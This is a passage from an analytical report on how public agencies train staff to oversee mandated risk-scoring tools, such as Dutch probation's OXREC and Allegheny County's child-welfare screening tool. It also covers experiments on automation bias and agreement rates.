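The UK government publishes records of algorithmic tools in the public sector on a standard form that includes an entry for "required training". Hampshire and Thames Valley Police's record, *DARAT*, describes a tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. In the training entry, the two forces wrote that officers would need training, but that nobody had designed it yet because the tool was still in development.

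That order of work is sensible, and other parts of the record already contain much of what a good course would cover. The forces intended to teach supervisors what kinds of information the model lacks. They also expected to ask an officer for more evidence to lower the model's grade than to raise it. They report that the existing form put just under 47% of cases in the right one of three risk grades, as the new tool defines them, and that an early version of the new model did 20 percentage points better. Supervisors ought to know before they sign anything that the model would still misgrade about one case in three.

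### Judges who receive a score

In the Basque Country, judges are among the people who most need to understand the EPV, a 20-item questionnaire on partner violence, but they never operate it. The police have used it since 2009 because they had too few officers who could assess the risk themselves. An officer fills it in and sends the score to court with the rest of the report. A judge then decides, sometimes within an hour, whether to forbid the man to approach his partner. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) reports that judges receive the score without training, guidance or an explanation of how it was produced.

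The developers wrote that police, court and social service staff could easily apply the scale if they were "sufficiently trained in its administration". But a judge, who doesn't administer the scale, needs to know what the score means and when to doubt it. A course on filling in the form would teach her little about either.

Several facts would change how the judge read a score. "Low risk" means low compared with other men reported to the police, but a judge could easily take it to mean hardly any risk. A revised version of the tool replaces missing answers with average values, and the judge can't see whether a score rests on 20 answers or far fewer. In the developers' own data, 140 of the 269 severe cases (52%) fell below the cutoff for high risk. The developers chose that cutoff because a lower one would have labelled many more of the less severe cases as high risk.

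The 52% comes from 1,081 cases from 2005 and 2006, which the police themselves had sorted into severe and less severe. It doesn't measure how often the EPV fails to predict an attack, and Valdivia and colleagues found no data on this. Still, a judge who knew the figure would find a score below the cutoff much less reassuring.

In one of the researchers' examples, a woman's ex-husband was stalking her and her daughter. He walked around near their home and rang the entryphone, but no item on the questionnaire covered this, and the tool rated the risk of severe violence as low. The judge considered it high. The judge the researchers interviewed said he had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what a score was based on. He added that a defence lawyer can cite a low rating when arguing against restrictions, so the score may affect a hearing even if the judge distrusts it. It is unclear how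 typical his experience is, since he was the only judge interviewed and the research team included a judge from the Basque courts.

### Training lengths compared

Dutch probation provides the most detailed evidence. In February 2026 the Dutch government sent parliament *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) on the tools that probation officers use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Officers use one of the four tools, OXREC, for everybody, and the other three (STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007) only for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences.

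In the table, "not stated" means that the account in the last column gives no information. A course or a test may still have existed.

| Tool | Who gets training | Length | Content | Test | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OXREC, Netherlands | Probation officers | Not stated | The tool is reliable and supplements their judgement; they may depart from it with reasons | Not stated | Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid |
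| STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, Netherlands | Probation officers who assess men in sexual offence cases | About six months | Risk assessment of these men, including the tools in detail | Not stated | Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid |
| Harm score and prediction, West Midlands | Offender managers in two units | One session, an hour by one sergeant's account | Purpose and function of the dashboard | Not stated | Babuta |
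| EPV, Basque Country | Police: not stated. Judges: no training | Not stated for police | Not stated for police | Not stated for police | Valdivia and colleagues |
| DARAT, England (in development) | Officers who will use the tool | Not yet designed | Planned: what information the model lacks | Not yet designed | Hampshire and Thames Valley Police |

The empty test column is a problem for any agency that relies on its staff to catch errors. Attendance lists record only who attended, so the agency would need to test staff on outputs that include some wrong ones to learn who would notice them.

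### A compulsory score in Dutch probation

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and prisons about suspects and convicted people. An officer gathers information on nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, money, addiction and attitude. She must then complete the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OXREC) for everyone she assesses. It uses 13 facts, including age, sex, income and drug misuse, to estimate the percentage chances of general and of violent reoffending within one year and within two years. For general reoffending, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything above that as high. Officers used the tool more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

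The software enters the percentage and the category in the officer's report and immediately prompts her for her final judgement. She may depart from the category if she gives reasons. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid saw a risk of anchoring, where the number she has just seen pulls her judgement towards it. The probation service calls OXREC a "mirror" for the officer's own view. That description would be more convincing if she recorded her overall view before seeing the score.

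The officer's final judgement matched OXREC's in 78% of cases. Officers may have copied the tool or reached the same conclusion on their own, and the inspectorate could not establish what they would have decided without it.

It also interviewed five officers, who gave OXREC as much weight as their own estimate and said that it left them with less to think through and justify. In doubtful cases it was sometimes decisive. But some of them said that they still had to justify their estimate in full and could depart from the tool. Five officers are too few to represent the whole service, but a statistical study by the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, which the inspectorate cites, adds some support. In that study, OXREC and a person's offending history influenced officers' final judgements most, although the researchers did not consider the tool decisive. For violent reoffending, OXREC was the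 strongest factor.

### The coin toss

The training materials told officers that the risk tools supplement their judgement without replacing it, and that officers could depart from the result. But a podcast from the service's training academy told them that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. An officer who believed this would have no reason to depart from the result, even though the training allowed it.

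The podcast advised officers to use both the tool and their own judgement, and the service cites research that the combination can produce better advice than an officer's expertise alone. The coin was still an unfair comparison, because officers needed to hear how the tool itself performs against one. A common measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a person who reoffended has a higher score than a person who didn't. A coin would manage 50%. OXREC reached 75% on Swedish data and 68% in a test on 15,401 Dutch people, a level that the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid classes as "limited".

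The podcast also discussed what to do when OXREC rates the risk as low and the officer thinks it is medium. One speaker suggested that officers check whether the percentage was within a point or two of medium and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. The inspectorate read this as encouragement to adopt the tool's result. I find the remark ambiguous, since a score of 29% barely conflicts with a judgement of "medium" when medium starts at 30%. It would have been more useful to teach officers that the tool is far too imprecise for one point to matter.

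### What officers could have learned

The inspectorate concluded that officers did not learn enough about OXREC to judge for whom it was less reliable. Some of this was known before any officer used the tool. The original model gave a higher risk to people with a serious mental illness such as psychosis. The data for the Dutch test did not record such illness, so the version that the service introduced in 2018 treated everyone as free of it, and officers had no field to correct this. Even brief training could have told officers that the score was therefore too low for clients with psychosis.

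A course could also have covered where the model came from. Its developers at Oxford built it from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service also applied it to people who had never been in prison and to suspects who had not been convicted. For 11 of the 13 facts, the Dutch definition differed from the Swedish one. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteers and parents caring for their children. An officer who knew this might have been more careful with the score of a client whose only work was voluntary.

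In 2020 the Dutch professor Gijs van Dijck warned that one of OXREC's inputs, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The service replied that OXREC did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0–2% on average, but an input with so little effect is hard to justify keeping. Five years later, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the service had taken no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination through the neighbourhood score or through income, another likely stand-in. Officers couldn't allow for either in a particular case because the software didn't show the weight the model gives to each answer, although the weights were public.

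### Faults in the software

No course could have warned staff about some of the tool's errors, because the service did not know about them. The inspectorate examined the program code and found that since 2018 the software had used the formula for prisoners on people outside prison, and vice versa. The weight for drug misuse was also too low, at 0.512 instead of 0.571 for general reoffending. The software also treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had never been there, but the swapped formulas happened to cancel out this error for that group.

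The inspectorate then estimated the combined effect of these faults and of the missing inputs, such as serious mental illness. It calculated the result for every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, both correctly and as the service's software did. For general reoffending, the software gave the wrong category in about 21% of combinations, more often too low (14.4%) than too high (6.7%). For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%. When a member of parliament later spoke of "about a quarter" of cases, the state secretary for justice, Van Bruggen (2026), answered with the inspectorate's figures in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*.

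The 21% is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of people. Each combination counts once, whether it fits thousands of clients or none. The simulation therefore can't support applying the percentage to 43,500 uses, which would give about 9,000 wrong categories a year.

Even the direction of the errors is less certain for real clients. The swapped formulas raised the estimates for people outside prison and lowered them for prisoners. If people outside prison make up a larger share of actual clients than of the simulated combinations, overestimates were more common in practice than in the simulation.

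Nobody has measured whether the wrong categories changed any advice or sentence. Van Bruggen told parliament that it was impossible to find out afterwards, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that no one can reconstruct. If the software had stored each officer's estimate before showing her the score, someone could at least compare the two now. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), another written exchange with parliament, the state secretary answered "no" when asked whether any cases were known in which the algorithms had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavy sentence. That answer is not very reassuring, because there is no way to look for such cases. The inspectorate found references to OXREC in 97 published rulings, so the scores did reach the courts.

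### Six months of training

The officers who assess men in sexual offence cases are much better prepared. They train for about six months, and the manuals for their three tools run to more than 560 pages. The tools are also easier to follow. STATIC-99R adds up points for ten facts that don't change, such as earlier convictions. STABLE-2007 covers things that can change slowly, such as impulsiveness, and ACUTE-2007 covers immediate warning signs, such as access to potential victims. Officers can see the points for every question, and the inspectorate found no faults in how the software calculated each tool's result.

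Yet their final judgements matched the tools in 82.1% of cases, slightly more often than with OXREC. The cases and the tools differ, so this doesn't show that longer training makes people more deferential. Better-informed officers might also agree more often because they have good reason to. STATIC-99R ranked offenders correctly 74% of the time in a Dutch study, compared with 68% for OXREC, although the study's data came from 1995 to 2002. The other two tools have had no known test in the Netherlands. Still, the high agreement rate is a reason not to assume that a longer course will by itself lead officers to depart from the tools more often.

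Good training also can't fully make up for poor presentation. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid pointed out that "high" on STATIC-99R begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, but on OXREC at 50% for general reoffending and 30% for violence. The software shows officers no percentages for the sexual offence tools, so an officer who uses both kinds of tool could easily assume that "high" means the same thing on each. The manuals also require officers who use more than one of the three sexual offence tools to combine the results, which the software doesn't do for them.

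### The pause in 2026

The probation service stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026, the state secretary announced that day in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Instead of using the score, officers continued to estimate the risk of reoffending by structured professional judgement, for instance with a check by a colleague. The three sexual offence tools remained in use.

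The inspectorate had told the service's directors about its first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using the tool until February. Van Bruggen explained that a pause affected many officers' daily work and that the service first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice. Some delay is understandable in an organisation of that size, but seven months is a long time to prepare for losing what the service described as a mirror. It suggests that the work depended on OXREC more than that description implied.

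The service intends to bring OXREC back once it has made all the improvements. In March 2026 the tool was still paused, and the state secretary expected to report to parliament on progress in the autumn. The plans include a full check of the software, a document for each tool accounting for its use, and a protocol for evaluating it. These could give trainers the facts about reliability they lacked before.

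The plans are less detailed on human oversight. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the service stressed that OXREC is only an aid and recognised that it must keep explaining this to staff. Officers had already heard that message in training, along with the one about the coin.

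## What experiments show about training and over-reliance

Dutch probation officers were told in training that they could depart from a risk score. In experiments, telling people to check a tool has done little to help them catch its errors. Training has worked better when it explained how people come to follow wrong advice, or when trainees saw the tool fail. Even then, many trainees still accepted wrong outputs afterwards. Very little of this evidence comes from public employees handling cases.

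Most of the experiments concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't warn them. The two are easy to separate in a cockpit but not in Molly's job, where a rating that is too low is both a wrong recommendation and a missing warning.

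### Early experiments with flight tasks

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, described experiments in which students used a simplified flight simulator. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever something needed a response. In one experiment, half of the 80 students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

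The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong recommendations, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the gauges or map in front of them showed otherwise.

Excessive faith in the aid can't fully explain this, because the students underestimated it. They guessed that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, and the true figure was 94%. This is awkward for any course that tries to prevent over-reliance mainly by teaching staff how often a tool is wrong. These students already thought it was wrong fairly often, and most of them followed it anyway. (The report is unclear about whether the more sceptical students did better than the rest.)

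The aid was still worth having. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency could reasonably accept some new errors in exchange for fewer errors overall, as long as it doesn't assume its staff will catch the new ones.

In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and a second that they must check every recommendation. SheTold a third group that they must check, and explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make two kinds of error as a result. Of six wrong recommendations, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the explanation made a statistically reliable difference. Working in pairs didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each recommendation.

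Cutting these errors by about a third is a good result for a small addition to the instructions. But the informed students still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, even though they had received the explanation in the same session and could see perfectly reliable instruments. The explanation also did not reduce omission errors.

### Practice with a tool that fails

People may learn more from seeing a tool fail than from hearing that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two of the ten faults in training, while it worked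 perfectly for the others.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed it). The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the second had learned in training. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little.

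For the last fault, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair. Training with missed alarms made no difference to this result. It had taught students to distrust the alarm but not the diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also summarise a 2006 experiment that found the opposite pattern. Students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

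So practice cases probably need to contain the errors the tool makes. If Molly practises only on families the tool rates too high, she may be no better at noticing a child it rates too low. More checking won't always be enough either, since about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to disprove it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects both beginners and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Earlier research that Manzey worked on had shown that training reduces some of these errors. The review's conclusion is compatible with that result if "prevented" means eliminated, and it is not a reason to forgo training.

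### Courses for professionals

Studies of working professionals use more realistic courses but provide weaker evidence of what the courses achieve. *Evaluation of a Violence Risk (Threat) Assessment Training Program for Police* (Storey, Gibas and colleagues, 2011) reports on 73 police officers, civilian support staff and prosecutors who took a course on assessing the risk of violence. The course covered mental disorder and several instruments for structuring professional judgement. Afterwards, the participants knew more, analysed a written case better and felt more confident.

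The course evidently taught people something about risk assessment. But Storey and colleagues compared participants' results before and after the course, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests twice. None of the three measures shows whether someone would notice a wrong output. The gain in confidence is especially hard to interpret, because a confident officer might be more willing to override a score or just more certain that she had filled in the form correctly.

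*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a more direct test, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

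Twenty hours is much longer than most of the courses in the previous section, but it did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because everyone had it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or twice as many. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 physicians in the trial were trained before access to the model was randomised.

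The comparison group received correct advice, so the 14-point gap may include the benefit of that advice as well as the harm done by wrong advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested help given with the case instead of in a course. All 72 physicians had AI training, and three of the six recommendations they received contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two cues separately, so it is unclear which one helped. If it was the traffic light, an agency could copy the idea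 only with an independent way to tell which of its tool's outputs were doubtful.

### Accountability pressure

In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that making people answer for their results may be another remedy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that accountability reduces automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but not if the researchers had made them accountable.

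Accountability was a less successful remedy with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing it had no significant effect on how pilots performed in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Accountability may help students because they otherwise have nothing to answer for, whereas pilots already expect to answer for a flight. Frontline staff are probably more like the pilots, since their names are already on their decisions. Some mandates also require staff to explain only their departures from the tool, which is a different kind of pressure from the one these students felt.

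### Following the advice that fits

People can also follow a tool too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion, or follow it only when it agrees with them. The largest experiment here, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In it, 1,411 banking or human resources professionals in Italy and Germany each chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. They earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had actually performed.

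Some participants decided alone, while others saw recommendations from one of two models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" model used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model at least as much as others followed the fair one. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and against Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

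Yet participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That description is accurate but a little too reassuring, because a model that shifts thousands of choices slightly in the same direction can change who gets the jobs and loans, even if no individual defers to it much.

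Their paper also concludes that participants followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. The evidence for this is weaker, because participants' preferences affected their choices about as much without a model as with one.

Selective following appeared more clearly in survey experiments with Dutch participants, who saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. But with either source, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite research by Selten and colleagues in which street-level bureaucrats trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement.

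A lesson on over-reliance may do little about this problem. A worker who questions most of the tool's outputs can seem like an ideal overseer and still accept the errors that match her prejudices, and her agreement rate would not show that she does this.

### Why the results differ

Findings differ partly because researchers define automation bias differently. Skitka counted how often people followed wrong recommendations, while the Dutch experiments compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and from an expert. Someone who accepts bad advice equally often from both shows no automation bias by the second measure, even though she misses the algorithm's mistakes.

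According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the type of task and the level of automation also indicate whether people are likely to rely on a tool too much or too little. Most people are happy to leave a tedious task like watching gauges to a machine, but many professionals think they are good at choosing employees. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation. A social worker might well feel the same about a family, though she may have as little time to spare as the students in the joystick experiment.

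Expertise gives only limited protection against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experienced radiologists could presumably compare the suggestion with a firmer view of their own, which a short course on a tool can't give a new caseworker.

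*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to verify. It also reports that explaining how the AI reached its output doesn't consistently help and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

How much people rely on a recommendation also depends on when they see it, as the inspectorate feared in Dutch probation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two studies in which people adhered more to a recommendation when they saw it at the start than when they first gave a provisional judgement. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had to state what they valued in an applicant before seeing any recommendations, which may partly explain why they followed so few.

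Feedback and stakes probably matter, but these experiments provide less evidence about them. The spacecraft students became more alert after one missed fault, whereas the bankers and recruiters complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Most participants risked a few euros or nothing. With a child's safety at stake, a worker might check more carefully, or she might be more anxious to follow the tool so that she could point to its advice if something went wrong.

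### What carries over to a mandated tool

People probably also tend to let a tool's errors through when the tool is compulsory and their caseload is heavy. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. A Tech Policy Press commentary argues that productivity targets have a similar effect because they encourage staff to accept outputs routinely.

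The benefits of training may carry over less well to Molly's work. Skitka's explanation gave students a reason to check, and to do so they only had to glance at a gauge that was never wrong. Molly would have to phone a school or visit a family, and might still not know whether the rating was right. Many of her tool's errors are also less clear-cut than a false alarm. If a tool estimates a child's risk of harm at 10% and the child is harmed, the estimate may still have been sound. Training can teach her to notice when a decisive fact is missing from the form, but no experiment described here tested that skill.

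The experiments also do not show how long the benefits last. The students in the two laboratory studies took their tests in the same session as their training. A caseworker might use a tool for years after a single course, and if the tool is usually right, she will gradually learn to stop checking it.

The table lists what the researchers varied in the main studies. "Not varied" means that all participants had the same training, or that training was not part of the experiment.

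| Study | Participants | What differed between groups | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 144 students | Instructions, a second crew member, a prompt to verify | Varied in content |
| Bahner and colleagues | 24 engineering students | Whether the aid missed faults in training | Varied in content |
| Storey and colleagues | 73 criminal justice professionals | No groups: scores before and after a course | Not varied |
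| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | Whether the advice contained errors | Not varied |
| *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | 72 physicians | Accuracy cues beside the advice | Not varied |
| Mosier and colleagues | Professional pilots | Accountability | Not varied |
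| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 banking and human resources professionals | No model, a fair model or a generic model | Not varied |

Trials with public employees are rare. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. The experiment tested whether managers or an algorithm should assign cases, not how analysts treat a recommendation about a case.

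No published trial appears to have varied both the length of training and whether staff must use or follow the tool. The combination matters because an extra day of training might help staff who are free to act on their doubts but not those who need a supervisor's approval each time they depart from the tool. To find out, an agency could randomly assign offices to short or long training and to a loose or strict mandate, then test all the staff several months later on the same cases, including some where the tool's output is wrong.

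## How staff use mandated recommendations in practice

Agencies usually record both the tool's recommendation and the staff's final decision. The easiest figure to calculate from these records is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two match. Dutch probation officers matched OXREC in 78% of cases, and Spanish police keep the rating their domestic-violence tool gives in about 95%. These rates can't show whether officers in either country are using their own judgment.

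### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to investigate a call about a child, and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Two offices each handle 1,000 such cases and override the tool 50 times. In Office A, every override corrects an error, so staff make 950 right decisions. In Office B, the overrides are random. They correct five errors and replace 45 right answers with wrong ones, leaving 860 right decisions.

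Both offices agree with the tool 95% of the time, but Office A's overrides halved the number of errors, while Office B's added 40. Two other measures distinguish the offices: the share of the tool's errors that staff catch, and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly override.

| | Office A | Office B | An office that never overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 100% |
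| Errors caught | 50 of 100 (50%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 0 of 100 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 0 of 900 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 0 of 900 |
| Right decisions | 950 | 860 | 900 |

If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, overriding a yes-or-no tool improves decisions overall only when more than half of the overrides correct errors. Reaching that threshold takes real skill when the tool is right 90% of the time, because overriding it at random would correct an error only once in ten overrides. Full agreement is not ideal either, since staff who never made a mistake would agree with this tool in 90% of cases.

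As with the Dutch officers, the agreement rate doesn't show whether staff reached the tool's conclusion on their own or copied it.

The two better measures require someone to know the right answer, which is rare in casework. If Molly closes a case and the county hears nothing more, the child may be safe, or further harm may have gone unreported. If she sends an investigator, the family may get help that prevents the harm the tool predicted, and a sound prediction will look like a false alarm. Researchers who study real agencies therefore use substitutes for the right answer, such as a corrected score or later hospital admissions, or they measure only how much decisions changed, not whether they were accurate.

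### Allegheny County's supervisor rule

The best-known case is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 for the staff who answer its child-welfare hotline. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that before the launch, these staff attended a three-hour session on what risk modelling is, how the developers built the model and how well it predicts.

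Once a worker has entered the details of a call, the model predicts how likely each child in the household is to be reported again and how likely the county is to remove the child from home. It scores each prediction from 1 to 20, and the software shows the worker the highest score. She then recommends whether to investigate. If the removal score is 18 or more, she needs a supervisor's approval to close the call. The county called this a "mandatory screen-in", meaning a compulsory investigation.

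*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova) found that staff investigated only 66% of the calls flagged for mandatory investigation. For the other third, a worker wanted to close the call and a supervisor agreed.

The rule probably did change decisions, though. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of calls whose correctly calculated score would have triggered the rule. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. These calls don't quite match the ones that were actually flagged. The overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45%, presumably because the county had a limited number of investigators, so the tool's arrival shifted investigations towards high-scoring families.

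This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of seeing a score from the effect of needing approval, because the county introduced both on the same day. A 2022 revision of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* offers some evidence from a regression that accounts for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. On average, the link between the score and the decision was about as strong after the tool arrived as before, when nobody could see a score. But staff became much more likely to investigate calls above the threshold. If staff had been responding to the score itself, the link should have grown stronger across the whole scale.

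This suggests that the flag and the supervisor influenced decisions more than the score did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers' checks showed that their model fitted the data imperfectly and that the score may have had some extra influence among high-scoring calls. But Cheng and Chouldechova's results support the same interpretation, since they found no reliable link between the exact score and the decision among flagged calls.

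### Decisions on wrong scores

Allegheny also provides a rare record of how staff behave when a tool is wrong. A software fault made some database queries return zero, so a family with several earlier reports might appear to have none. Staff often saw a lower score than the model should have produced, and occasionally a higher one. The researchers later obtained the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

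Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but around 30% of the rest. Later outcomes supported these choices. Among the families investigated in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 57% of the calls flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged calls. Workers and supervisors together therefore set aside about 43% of the false flags, but also nearly a third of the correct ones. Their overrides caught errors more often than chance would have, but not by a wide margin.

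In this study, a correct score is only the one the model should have shown. It doesn't include what the caller has just said, which the county also expected staff to weigh. A worker who closes a high-scoring call because the caller described nothing that counts as neglect has done her job, so it would be unfair to call those overrides of correct flags "spoiled". Because "correct" here only means correctly calculated, the study also can't show whether staff notice when a correct score is misleading about a particular child.

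The 2022 revision adds the caveat that the fault was not random. It mostly replaced real counts with zeros, so it affected families with a recorded history. A worker who ignored the score and read the county's records, which were still correct, would investigate these families more often than others with the same displayed score. The researchers observed this same pattern. It is good evidence that staff did not follow the tool blindly, but weaker evidence that they recognised particular scores as wrong.

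Staff compensated for the fault call by call, but nobody on the hotline knew it existed. It lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. This should worry any agency that relies on frontline staff to detect a broken tool. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had listed the facts behind each score. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

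Allegheny staff also had the advantage that they could find the missing facts in the records with a few clicks, and many had learned to read those records before the score was introduced. Dutch probation officers could not have used client files in this way to detect that their software was applying the wrong formula, because nothing in a file would have contradicted the result.

Even in Allegheny, the revised analysis found a slight automation bias in the calls where the mandate was strictest, which staff could close only with a supervisor's approval.

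### Newer and more experienced staff

Cheng and Chouldechova examined 28,736 calls that 76 workers handled between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven of the workers had done the job both before and after the tool arrived, 16 had joined later, and the rest were temporary. If staff coped because of experience from before the tool, the county will eventually lose that experience as the 11 leave.

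The newer permanent staff followed the score a little more closely than senior staff did. For calls with similar details, each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points with a newer worker and 0.8 with a senior one. From the lowest score to the highest, the chance rose by roughly 21 percentage points with newer staff and 15 with senior staff. Senior workers investigated more calls at every score.

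However, experience did not seem to help staff deal with wrong scores. When the displayed score was too low, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate than for similar calls where the same score was correct, and this difference hardly varied with experience. When the score was too high, they were only about 4 percentage points less likely to investigate.

Newer staff may rely more on the tool, or they may have learned from it to weigh a family's history as the model does. The study measures how closely decisions match the score, not whether the decisions were good. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain some of the difference. The results do not support the idea that veterans are the ones who catch the errors. They also cannot show what the three-hour course achieved, because all the permanent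 staff were supposed to have taken it.

Cheng and Chouldechova also show that comparing staff decisions at the same score can easily mislead. At almost every displayed score, staff investigated calls about Black children more often than calls about white children, which looks like the selective following seen in some experiments. But the fault had made scores too low more often for Black children, and the gap nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for this.

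### A duty to look at the score

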